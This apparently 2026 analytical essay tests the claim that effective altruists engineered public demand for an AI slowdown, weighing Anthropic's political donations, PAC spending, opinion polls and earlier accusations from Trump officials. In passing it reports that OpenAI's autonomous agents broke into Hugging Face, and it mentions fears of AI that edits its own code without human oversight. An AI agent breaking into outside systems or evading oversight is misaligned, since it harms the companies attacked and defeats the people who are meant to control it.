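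Wang's argument ends with the claim that Anthropic is the main funder of Public First Action. Anthropic gave the group $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. But the group said it had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and only a quarter of that came from Anthropic. Adding the July gift to both figures raises Anthropic's share to 40%. Anthropic may well be the largest single donor, and Citation Needed's *Public First* also calls it the network's chief funder, but outsiders cannot check because Public First Action does not publish its donors.

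In April, Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had barred Public First Action from using the first gift to influence federal elections. When it announced the second gift, Anthropic (2026) wrote that neither gift could be used to influence any federal, state or local race. The Jobs and Democracy PAC, which Adler supported, exists to influence races, so none of Anthropic's $40 million reached it if Public First Action kept to the terms.

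The condition restrains the network less than it seems to, because Anthropic can increase the group's election spending without paying for any of it. A 501(c)(4) may not make election work its primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that election work must stay below half of its spending. Each dollar Anthropic pays for public education therefore lets the group spend up to about a dollar of someone else's money on elections.

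Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action disclosed the condition until Transformer asked whether the gift broke a ban on political contributions by government contractors. Bloomberg, the Washington Post and Transformer had assumed that Anthropic was paying for election advertising. Transformer thought the confusion had probably helped Public First Action, because politicians and other donors believed the group could compete with its richer opponents.

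Money from people at Anthropic did reach the committee by another route. Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC on 4 May, and five other employees gave about $2.15 million in June. During that quarter the super PAC passed $3.3 million to the Jobs and Democracy PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). These gifts connect Anthropic's leadership to the committee much better than Wang's chain does, but they don't connect the leadership to Adler, who had donated earlier and may simply have liked the same candidates.

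Wang could have given more weight to the $15.4 million from Public First Action, because the committee's filings name only the nonprofit, not its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised the network for this in April. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Public First Action, has said that its donors include employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X, according to a news report that Rep. Ted Lieu's office republished. No public record shows whether a few wealthy effective altruists supplied most of the money, but if they did, voters who saw the advertisements had good reason to want to know.

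### What the groups asked for

Public First Action's priorities in February, as Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) listed them, were:

- more public information about what AI companies are doing
- no federal override of state AI laws without a strong national standard
- export controls on AI chips
- regulation of the gravest risks

None of these would directly limit the pace of AI development in the United States. Export controls are meant to slow China's.

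Anthropic went further in July. It called for independent testing of dangerous models and civil penalties for unsafe practices, and wrote that governments should "ultimately have a way to slow or block" the deployment of models that could cause a catastrophe. This power would apply to the release of particular models, and Anthropic did not ask the government to use it yet. Its position resembles that of *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked for the means to slow down later. Wang could fairly say the company supports building those means, but its donations, as the donor and the recipient describe them, did not pay for a campaign to slow AI now.

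Anthropic announced the second gift on 21 July, the same day that OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The shared date is weak evidence of coordination, since a company would normally need more than a day to arrange a $20 million donation. The announcement also doesn't mention the break-in. Its main example of rapid progress is Anthropic's own model Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software flaws earlier in the year.

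### The spending against regulation

Leading the Future, the largest AI political network in the 2026 elections, is a group of super PACs that supports lighter regulation. It started in August 2025 and had raised $50.8 million by the end of that year. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also major donors. Other backers include the AI company Perplexity, the investor Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir.

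Leading the Future says it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, well above the total in its filings. Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries* traced $75.1 million from the AI industry to the network over the whole election cycle, compared with $15.4 million for the Jobs and Democracy PAC. A separate nonprofit, run by a former deputy chief of staff to President Trump, announced plans to spend another $100 million, though US tax rules stop it from spending most of that on campaigns.

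The gap in election spending was narrower. By 22 June Leading the Future had spent $26.3 million and the Public First groups $18.9 million, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an unsigned online tracker. But Leading the Future had $31 million in the bank at midyear, while the Public First super PAC had about $494,000.

The two networks don't divide strictly by party. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that one of Leading the Future's committees had done more than three quarters of the AI-related PAC spending in Texas congressional races by mid-March, all of it for Republicans. Public First's network has a committee for each party, and its Republican committee supported a House candidate in Texas.

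The most direct fight was in New York's 12th congressional district. The Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $15.03 million there to support Alex Bores, a state legislator and the main author of New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI developers to be more open about safety. That was 81% of the committee's spending on races by December. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* reported that Think Big, one of Leading the Future's committees, spent millions against Bores, who lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher. Wang says that effective altruists were "consolidating inordinate influence", but the committee Wang singled out lost its largest contest.

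The November results give little sign that AI money decided who won. Citation Needed's *Elections* lists 20 candidates who took gifts from AI companies' PACs or executives in races where no AI super PAC was active:

| Outcome | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Won in November | 11 |
| Lost in November | 3 |
| Lost a primary | 4 |
| Did not run | 1 |
| Still awaiting a result | 1 |

In October, the Cook Political Report, which rates how competitive races are, had favoured the party of all 11 winners. The three who lost were Republicans in seats that Cook rated as toss-ups or leaning towards the Democrats. One of them, Representative Zach Nunn of Iowa, had received $146,751. In North Carolina's Senate race, industry donors gave to both candidates. Donors who choose likely winners, or who support both sides, usually want to be on good terms with whoever takes office.

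### Whether Anthropic's money is effective altruists' money

Anthropic has closer ties to effective altruism than Guidelight does. Torres calls it "basically an EA organization" and counts Dario Amodei among the first effective altruists. Its early investors included Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried's FTX, which bought a stake of about $500 million in 2022. FTX's bankruptcy managers later sold the stake. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. She told Wired in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term "effective altruism". Her statement deserves some weight, but the movement's name had become a liability after FTX, and a company preparing to sell shares to the public had good reason to avoid the association.

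But a company is distinct from its owners, leaders and employees, and the payments in this dispute came from different sources. The $40 million came from Anthropic, which earns most of its revenue from business customers and whose largest investors include Amazon and Google. An early shareholder does not normally choose which nonprofits the company supports. Calling the $40 million effective altruists' money would require evidence that they controlled the decision to give it, or that Anthropic's leaders gave it for the movement's reasons.

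Commercial motives could also explain the gift. Citation Needed notes that some critics say Anthropic pushes for rules that would help its business. Two trackers give the Jobs and Democracy PAC opposite labels. Transformer calls it "pro-safety", while Citation Needed classes it as supporting candidates friendly to the AI industry. Both labels could be accurate if Anthropic believes in rules that also benefit its business.

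AnthroPAC donates like an ordinary corporate committee. It gave money to leaders of both parties, including Chuck Schumer and Tom Emmer, and $15,000 to each of the four main party committees for House and Senate campaigns. Someone trying to do the most good per dollar would probably not have spread $198,250 across 81 politicians, many of them in safe seats.

The employees' personal gifts look much more like the movement's giving. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* reported that members of LessWrong, an online forum popular with rationalists, publicly urged one another to support particular candidates. These included Bores and Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's AI transparency law. Anthropic's staff gave $263,000 to Bores's campaign and $202,199 to Wiener's, according to Transformer's *Anthropic*.

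This may be the clearest example of coordinated political giving by people close to effective altruism, and it took place on a public website. The donors favoured politicians who had already written AI safety laws. Bores's campaign alone received almost 19 times the $14,000 that the two employees gave Obernolte.

### Whether a donation explains a bill

AnthroPAC gave $2,500 to Nathaniel Moran, Lieu's partner on the Kill Switch Act, and $1,000 to Erin Houchin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act. It gave nothing to Lori Trahan, that bill's lead Democrat. About one in eight House members received a donation from AnthroPAC, so the four recipients among these five sponsors are far more than would be expected by chance.

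That association is real, but it doesn't show that the gifts came first or caused anything. Companies give to politicians who already work on issues affecting their business, because they most need to talk to them. According to Quiver Quantitative, Lieu's earlier bills included one to make federal agencies follow a government framework for managing AI risks. Obernolte was prominent in AI policy by 2025, before AnthroPAC existed.

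The two employees gave to Obernolte in May, a month before he and Trahan published their first draft and more than two months before the Hugging Face break-in. They may have wanted to encourage the draft, but they can't have been paying for a response to the break-in.

Wang uses tech donations to explain why Obernolte proposed AI regulation, but in 2025 critics used them to explain why he opposed it. He and Senator Ted Cruz were then supporting a moratorium on state AI rules, and Accountable.US's *Cruz, Obernolte Have Accepted Major Donations from Big Tech* publicised $144,850 that the two had received from the technology industry over their careers, including gifts from Sam Altman and Meta. Obernolte's own views explain both positions more simply. He wanted Congress to set the rules in place of the states, and the FRONTIER Act would do that.

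Research on campaign finance gives some support to a weaker version of Wang's suspicion. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder's *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003) reviewed about 40 studies of donations and votes in Congress. In roughly three out of four cases, donations had no statistically significant effect or an effect in the unexpected direction. But Kalla and Broockman showed in a 2016 experiment that donations can buy access. A political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings and told a randomly chosen group of them that the attendees were donors. Those offices made senior officials available three to four times as often as the others.

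Anthropic could already reach lawmakers through its lobbyists. It spent more than $3.5 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The first-half total is about 18 times what AnthroPAC gave to all 81 candidates. In the second quarter, the company's lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress to discuss subjects that included AI safety standards. If Anthropic influenced either bill, it is much more likely to have done so through its lobbyists than through a $3,500 donation.

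The content of the FRONTIER Act gives that idea some support. The day after Obernolte and Trahan released the new text, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that it focused too narrowly on catastrophic risks. The Revolving Door Project points out that Anthropic has long championed that approach. Obernolte's staff may have taken it from the company or from the many others who argue for it. A draft with Anthropic's edits would settle the question.

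The complaint also counts against Wang's account of a single network. Carson, who runs the group that received Anthropic's $40 million, helped found Americans for Responsible Innovation.

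## Other calls for a slowdown and the state of public opinion

Whether the alleged campaign was decisive depends partly on how many people already wanted a slowdown, and polls from before July give a rough idea. Some people also favoured a slower pace for reasons that had little to do with effective altruism.

### The proposals of June and July

In June, Anthropic proposed a voluntary mechanism for monitoring and enforcing a pause in AI development. Monitoring would be needed because a rival could carry on in secret. According to Dispatches, the company was worried about "recursive" AI, which edits its own code without human knowledge or oversight. In April, it had delayed the general release of its model Mythos because of the model's hacking ability, and let selected corporations build defences first. The Dispatches essay, which is hostile to the whole industry, dismissed the proposal as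 a "throwaway response to a looming apocalypse".

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei made a related complaint that political institutions move slowly. He compared them to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello, and contrasted them with AI models, which had learned in four years to write most of the code at major AI companies.

The plan of 9 July, from the AI Futures Project, was much more ambitious. Written by six people, including Thomas Larsen and the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later encouraged Coxon to resign, it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. It recommended a deal among all the major powers, centred on a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Companies in several countries would then scale up slowly and in view of one another. Kokotajlo told Axios that AI companies should be open about "everything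 but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders could check their work.

Anthropic presumably paid for its own proposal. Axios did not report who funds the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit. A list of its donors would show whether the usual EA funders paid for its plan. But neither proposal can count as independent of the alleged network, given Kokotajlo's part in Coxon's story and Anthropic's early investors.

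Both proposals predate the Hugging Face incident, which is consistent with Wang's word "premeditated", but both were public. The AI Futures Project published its plan two days before OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face, and Kokotajlo did not sound as if he expected an opportunity to advance it. He told Axios that it was worth recommending the right policy even if "your audience is probably not going to listen".

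The two proposals also differ too much to look like parts of one programme. Anthropic wanted an option to pause, while Kokotajlo and Larsen wanted to take perhaps a decade over development that they feared would otherwise take a year. The employees' letter of 28 July was closer to Anthropic's position.

### What the company leaders and the president wanted

Within a week of Coxon's post, Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, whose title echoes the letter he had signed in July. *AI leaders call for a slowdown* (Foster, 2026) summarises the essay as arguing that AI development is advancing at an unsafe pace. The article also describes a week of apocalyptic predictions from insiders and demands from leading AI companies for government regulation.

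Sam Altman also called for a slower pace that month. This was a bigger change for him than for Amodei, because he was not among the letter's first signatories and OpenAI had written only that the world might need to pace AI at some point. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes the company leaders as asking for a slowdown that would let government regulation catch up. This request goes further than Anthropic's option to pause, but falls far short of a delay until 2040. It also leaves each company free to keep its present speed until a rule requires it to slow down.

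Both men had commercial reasons to support a slowdown and to oppose one. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, and investors pay for growth, which a slowdown would threaten. But a slowdown that bound everyone would help the companies that already have the best models, because they could keep selling them while competitors struggled to catch up. OpenAI had a more specific reason to support one, since its largest planned training run of one kind was still on hold in late August after the Hugging Face incident, and a common slowdown would have kept rivals from overtaking it in the meantime. These motives don't show that either man was insincere, but they do make the men's support weak evidence of EA influence, since a purely self-interested executive might have said the same.

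President Trump rejected a slowdown because he thought China would gain an advantage. This fits his earlier policy. Dispatches describes his aim as American "dominance" in AI, although by March 2026 he had accepted some regulation on popular concerns such as child safety and electricity prices. Trump took the prisoner's dilemma with China as a reason to keep racing, whereas the letter's signatories wanted to solve it by building ways to check what the other side is doing.

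An international slowdown needs the American president's support, and he refused it in September, when public attention was at its height. His refusal also limits how much the alleged campaign can have achieved.

### Whether people think AI is moving too fast

Pollsters have asked Americans about the pace of AI in similar words since early 2026. Respondents usually choose between "too quickly", "about right" and "too slowly".

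In January, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 57% of respondents thought AI was moving too fast. The next month, 63% said the same in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

Two polls for The Economist are the best pair for judging how the Hugging Face incident affected public opinion, because YouGov asked about the pace of AI in both, once before the incident and once after. The first poll ran from 29 May to 1 June (YouGov, 2026) and surveyed 1,604 adult citizens, according to Weimer (2026) in *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It*. The second surveyed 1,559 adult citizens from 25 to 27 July (YouGov, 2026). It began four days after OpenAI's disclosure and ended the day before the employees' letter appeared, so it measured the early reaction to the incident before the letter could affect responses.

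The latest poll comes from a partnership between the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports interviews with 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, about two weeks after Coxon's post and the warnings from Amodei and Altman.

| Fieldwork in 2026 | Pollster | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Too fast, among those who chose an answer |
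|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17–23 February | Pew Research Center | 63% | 19% | 2% | 75% |
| 29 May–1 June | YouGov | 65% | 22% | 1% | 74% |
| 25–27 July | YouGov | 63% | 24% | 2% | 71% |
| 24–28 September | AP-NORC | 64% | 27% | 8% | 65% |

In February, nearly two thirds of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. The share was almost the same in late September, after a summer of unusually heavy publicity about the technology.

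The apparent reversal of opinion in the last column is probably an effect of the polling method. Pew offered "not sure" as an answer and 16% chose it. AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, so almost everyone picked one. Undecided people who have to choose may well settle on "about right". Pew and AP-NORC also recruit differently from YouGov, which draws on volunteers, while NORC's panel is a probability sample. Comparisons between pollsters can easily be off by several points.

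The July YouGov poll had a margin of error of about 3.3 points. If the earlier YouGov poll had the same margin, the margin on the difference between them is about 4.7 points, and the true change could have been anything from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 3. The incident may have had a small effect that the polls missed, but it is unlikely to have had a large one on this question.

Another Economist/YouGov poll earlier in May put the "too fast" share at 71%, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The wording may have differed. If the wording was the same, the share fell six points in a few weeks with no obvious cause, a larger change than any in the table's "too fast" column.

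### Whether people think AI could destroy humanity

From 29 May to 3 June, the magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters, and 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction. In a mid-September Politico poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. These figures don't show that fear more than doubled over the summer, because the first counts people who thought extinction was likely and the second counts people who saw at least a moderate risk of it.

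But the questions are different, so the same person could be counted in the 63% and not in the 27% without having changed their mind. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 15%, for example, would not call it likely but might well call it a moderate risk.

The Politico figure appeared about a week after Coxon's post, and the press connected the two. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) presented the result as following warnings from industry figures. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, took it as a sign that most people believed what AI leaders were telling them. That is possible, but a single poll can't show that opinion changed, or why.

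Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Of those who answered, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. This is again a different question, since people can worry about something they think is improbable.

In Quinnipiac's poll, 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% expected more good than harm. Those numbers had changed little since March, which was before the incident, the letter and the resignation.

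Opinion has moved over a longer period, but only on one side of politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% recently, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The parties now also differ on the pace of AI development. In AP-NORC's September poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In YouGov's polling, the gap was only five points at the start of June, with 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans, but it had grown to 12 points by late July because the Republican share had fallen to 56%.

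The samples for each party are small, so the size of that drop is uncertain. Still, if a campaign tried to frighten the whole country over the summer, it does not seem to have worked on Republicans.

The rise in fear of AI among liberals has at least two possible explanations. Liberals may have grown more afraid because they distrust the Trump administration and the technology executives close to it. Or AI safety advocates, who lean left themselves, may have reached liberal audiences more easily, in which case effective altruists would be partly responsible for the change. The polls can't distinguish between these explanations.

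### What people want done about it

People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting the government to slow it down. Pollsters have asked about policy less often, but the results also suggest support for a slowdown.

In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between a careful approach to AI that manages potential risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 chose the careful approach. The wording probably helped, because few people will tell a pollster that they oppose being careful. But the question also mentioned the main drawback of going slowly, falling behind countries like China, and only 2 in 10 chose rapid advancement. President Trump later gave the same drawback as his reason for refusing a slowdown.

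In September, Quinnipiac offered four options for what AI companies should do:

- 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.
- 47% wanted them to slow down.
- The other two options and people with no opinion shared the remaining 23%.

On a separate question, 86% of respondents supported making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. The CBS News poll that month also found more support for slowing AI than for stopping it, according to the headline of *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

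Support for a pause goes back at least to 2023, when YouGov asked about halting some kinds of AI research. Critics complained that the order of the questions had primed people to be afraid. YouGov then ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens, which dropped a question about AI surpassing human intelligence and asked about a pause after the question about the end of humanity. The answers on AI concern were similar. In both polls, around 60% favoured a pause and about 20% opposed it.

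So a majority appears to have supported some sort of pause three years before the events that Wang describes. This is strong evidence that the alleged campaign of summer 2026 was not decisive. It is weaker evidence that effective altruism was not decisive over a longer period, because AI safety advocates were already active in 2023. That spring the Future of Life Institute, which helps pay for journalism about AI, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause, and YouGov borrowed some of its language. Holly Elmore, who came to AI safety through effective altruism at Harvard, had left her job after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and begun raising donations for what became PauseAI US. Many people had heard by then that experts were worried, though probably few had heard of Elmore.

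### What the polls can show about advocacy

Comparing polls from before and after a campaign isolates its effect only if nothing else happened in between. In the summer of 2026, the break-in, the employees' letter, Coxon's resignation, the executives' calls for a slower pace and AI's solution to a famous mathematical problem all came within about two months, and most pollsters asked only once or twice in that time. Long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is also rare, according to Our World in Data.

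Small effects are also hard to detect. If 64% of the public thinks AI is moving too fast, a pollster would need about 18,000 respondents in each of two polls to distinguish a one-point rise from chance, and more after weighting the answers. The YouGov and AP-NORC polls in the table each had about a twelfth to an eighth as many respondents.

The public also has reasons to dislike fast AI development that have nothing to do with extinction, most obviously the threat to jobs. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an earlier release under the same title, found that in March 7 in 10 Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In AP-NORC's September poll, roughly 8 in 10 people wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers, and about the same share wanted it to keep AI under human control. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told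 the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate all day and night.

Distrust of the companies is another reason. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. This is some evidence against the idea that those leaders' warnings frightened the public, although a warning that seems to go against the speaker's interests can persuade even people who distrust the speaker.

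Quinnipiac also asked respondents which concerned them more, and 52% chose humans using AI to do harm, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing harm, the fear that effective altruists are best known for. If the movement's work had shaped opinion as strongly as Wang suggests, the second number would probably be higher, especially two months after autonomous agents broke into a company.

Advocacy may have mattered more by making people care about a view they already held. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain (2026) pointed out in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that a quarter of voters thought AI would probably cause human extinction but did not rank it as an important issue. Blue Rose Research's January survey of 8,559 people placed AI 29th out of 39 issues, although it had gained importance faster than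 any other issue over the year. Politicians can safely ignore an opinion that doesn't change anyone's vote, so a letter or resignation that moved AI from 29th place to fifth could change policy even if the "too fast" share stayed at 64%.

There are signs of such a shift. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported that worry was also rising in Britain after the same week of warnings. The Argument could check whether AI has become more important to voters simply by repeating its June question.

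An experiment would separate the causes better. Researchers could randomly assign people to read a summary of the Hugging Face incident, the employees' letter, Coxon's post, an article about AI and jobs, or something unrelated, and then ask everyone the same questions. Comparing each group with the people who read something unrelated would show how persuasive each message was, but not how many people had come across it in real life or how many of those readers effective altruists had reached.

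### Supporters outside effective altruism

Some elected Democrats have asked for a slowdown directly. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quoted Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland as saying in September that "we need to pump the brakes" until there were rules to stop AI from doing grave harm, including compulsory safeguards and testing. Bernie Sanders has also promised a bill to pause AI development. The idea therefore has support on the left, where suspicion of large companies is much older than effective altruism. But both men spoke after Coxon's post, so we can't tell from their statements what they would have done without it.

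The Dispatches essay is a clearer example of a separate tradition, though it also cites well-known AI safety writers. Most of its complaints concern schools, art, friendship and communities near data centres. The author fears that people will stop thinking and creating if machines do both better, an objection that would apply even if AI were perfectly safe. The essay describes opposition to AI as "broad, varied, and growing" but says it still has little influence.

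The evidence so far from the right mostly shows unease. *Americans’ Approval of Artificial Intelligence Is Plummeting* (2026), published by the Christian news site *The Washington Stand* a month before the Hugging Face disclosure, asked whether society was doomed. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* describes a growing split over AI among American conservatives and mentions a new council at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, made up mostly of social and religious conservatives. It adds that left-wing politicians are more likely to want a moratorium, while the Trump administration has mostly preferred to "let it rip". Republican voters are less relaxed than their leaders, and 54% still thought in September that AI was developing too fast.

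## The same accusation from the Trump administration and other critics

Wang's accusation was familiar by October 2026. Journalists had been reporting on effective altruists' spending in Washington for three years, and Trump administration officials had repeated the charge as a slogan. Other critics looked at the same donors and concluded that the movement is too friendly to AI companies.

### Policy fellows in Washington

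In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was running an inquiry into AI regulation, and each of his three main allies on the subject had one of these fellows. Senator Richard Blumenthal had another, who came straight from OpenAI. The practice is legal because a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay people who work temporarily in Congress or a federal agency.

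The critics in Politico's story feared that the fellows would turn Congress towards the long-term dangers of AI and away from "more immediate rules that would tie the hands of tech firms". This is nearly the opposite of Wang's charge, since it accuses effective altruists of protecting AI companies. The argument also had a weakness, because Blumenthal sat on the Judiciary Committee, which had just announced plans to license AI, and licensing would restrict a company more than most rules would.

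About two years later, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* covered the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which runs a fellowship of this kind. Horizon started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy and received $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023. It had placed nine fellows with Republican members of Congress and six with Democrats, as well as others at the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and the White House.

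The Washington Examiner connected the fellows to export controls on advanced chips. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had a Horizon fellow in his office when, or shortly before, he introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones. Banks's office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Even if the fellow did, chip controls are meant to slow China's AI development, not America's.

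Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the fellowships a conflict of interest. Horizon replied, "we do not take or advance particular policy positions". It said that host offices direct the fellows' work and that it does not screen applicants for ideology. An unnamed person close to the institute said some fellows are sceptical of effective altruism.

The reply addresses the suspicion that donors give the fellows orders, but it doesn't fully address the milder suspicion that people who already worry about AI are more likely to apply. A senator who accepts a free adviser from this pool may get one who shares the donors' views, even though nobody selected for those views. Horizon could test this by surveying its applicants and comparing their opinions with those of other congressional technology staff.

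### Sacks and the $1 billion

David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, made the accusation about public opinion rather than Congress. In November 2025, he wrote on X that "propaganda money", which he put at $1 billion, from a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traced the figure to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of AI or a moratorium on it.

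Weiss-Blatt built up the total in stages. Techdirt's *2023* gave her earlier estimate, based on EA organisations' websites and public grant databases, that effective altruists had put $500 million into work on existential risk from AI since 2014. In a later post, preserved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, she wrote that two such estimates, of $500 million and $883 million, had left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute. Adding it to each gives about $1.17 billion and $1.55 billion.

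The money is real, but Sacks misdescribed it. The total covers about a decade and a whole field, including university laboratories and technical research. Roytburg notes that Open Philanthropy has paid for alignment research at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which a publicity campaign against AI would be unlikely to fund. One institute also received 43% to 57% of the total, depending on the estimate, and may not have spent all of it. To support his claim, Sacks would need to separate the money for persuading the public from the rest.

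His other evidence was a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in their press, politics and recent economic growth, so the gap could have many causes. A better comparison would be with other rich democracies where these donors have spent little. If people there are about as wary, the donations probably explain little of Americans' wariness.

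Open Philanthropy told Fortune that AI has enormous potential and also poses "unprecedented risks", and that it supports nonpartisan work on both. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, called the network "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt suggest. He said most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not the billionaires' main concerns. Polls from 2026 mostly support him on jobs. Weiss-Blatt maintains that the groups are a "top down" movement. She may be right about where their money comes from, but shared donors don't show that the groups take instructions.

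Sacks had interests of his own. He ran a venture capital firm, and by April 2026 he had left the White House post and started an AI super PAC, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

Better evidence for a campaign aimed at the public came from the Washington Post reporter Nitasha Tiku. This Week in Startups' *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex*, a newsletter item that takes its title from Sacks's phrase, summarised her reporting on the Future of Life Institute, the British nonprofit ControlAI and the Seismic Foundation. The three groups were working with influencers to warn that superintelligent AI could subjugate or destroy humanity. This is organised persuasion on Wang's subject. Whether it was also deceptive depends on what the influencers told their audiences. Taking money from ControlAI to make a video would be close to astroturfing if the video maker hid the payment, but disclosing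 it would make the video advertising.

### The Tarbell fellowships

The Washington Examiner extended the charge to newsrooms. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays the salaries of reporters it places at outlets such as Bloomberg, TIME, the Guardian and NBC News. Its programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. Open Philanthropy is its largest donor, and the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund each gave it between $100,000 and $1 million.

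The newspaper reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. It inferred that the donors were paying for stories that amplify their concerns. But its examples also included chatbots and eating disorders, deepfakes, cheating, bigotry and data centres' energy use. These are ordinary subjects for a technology reporter, and several are the immediate harms that Politico's critics had accused effective altruists of neglecting.

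The review also had no comparison group. Regulation is a common subject in AI news, so readers would need to know how often the fellows' colleagues on the same beat wrote about it. A researcher could count the topics in both sets of articles. Reporters who already worry about AI may be more likely to apply for the fellowship, so the researcher could also check whether the fellows' coverage changed when it began.

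Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, told the newspaper that the centre "maintains strict editorial independence from all funders and donors" and that fellows and newsrooms have complete autonomy. Tarbell also says it chooses fellows for their journalism and their understanding of AI. The Washington Examiner gave no example of a donor ordering or changing a story, and it acknowledged that some fellows had written about the benefits of AI.

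Editorial independence addresses only part of the complaint, though. NBC News took on its Tarbell fellow a month before it announced major layoffs. A newsroom that is short of money will cover more of whatever subject comes with a free reporter. Donors can therefore increase AI coverage without influencing what any article says. Foundations that pay for health or climate reporting have the same power.

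The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* repeated the accusation more crudely and called the programme a "fear factory". Any salaried reporter's work has a cost per article, so the figure in the headline is less damning than it sounds.

Open Philanthropy also gave $1 million in June 2025 to The Argument, the magazine whose 2026 poll asked voters about human extinction. The grant was for journalism on economic growth and related policies. Readers of the poll should know about the grant, and also that the magazine reported that few voters named AI as a top issue, a result its donor probably didn't welcome.

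### The Pentagon's slogan

On 14 September 2026, six days after Coxon resigned, the Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X and promised that the United States would stay "AI DOMINANT". (The date comes from the post's identification number.) The next day, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that leading administration figures had targeted effective altruism that week. *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, called their ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian".

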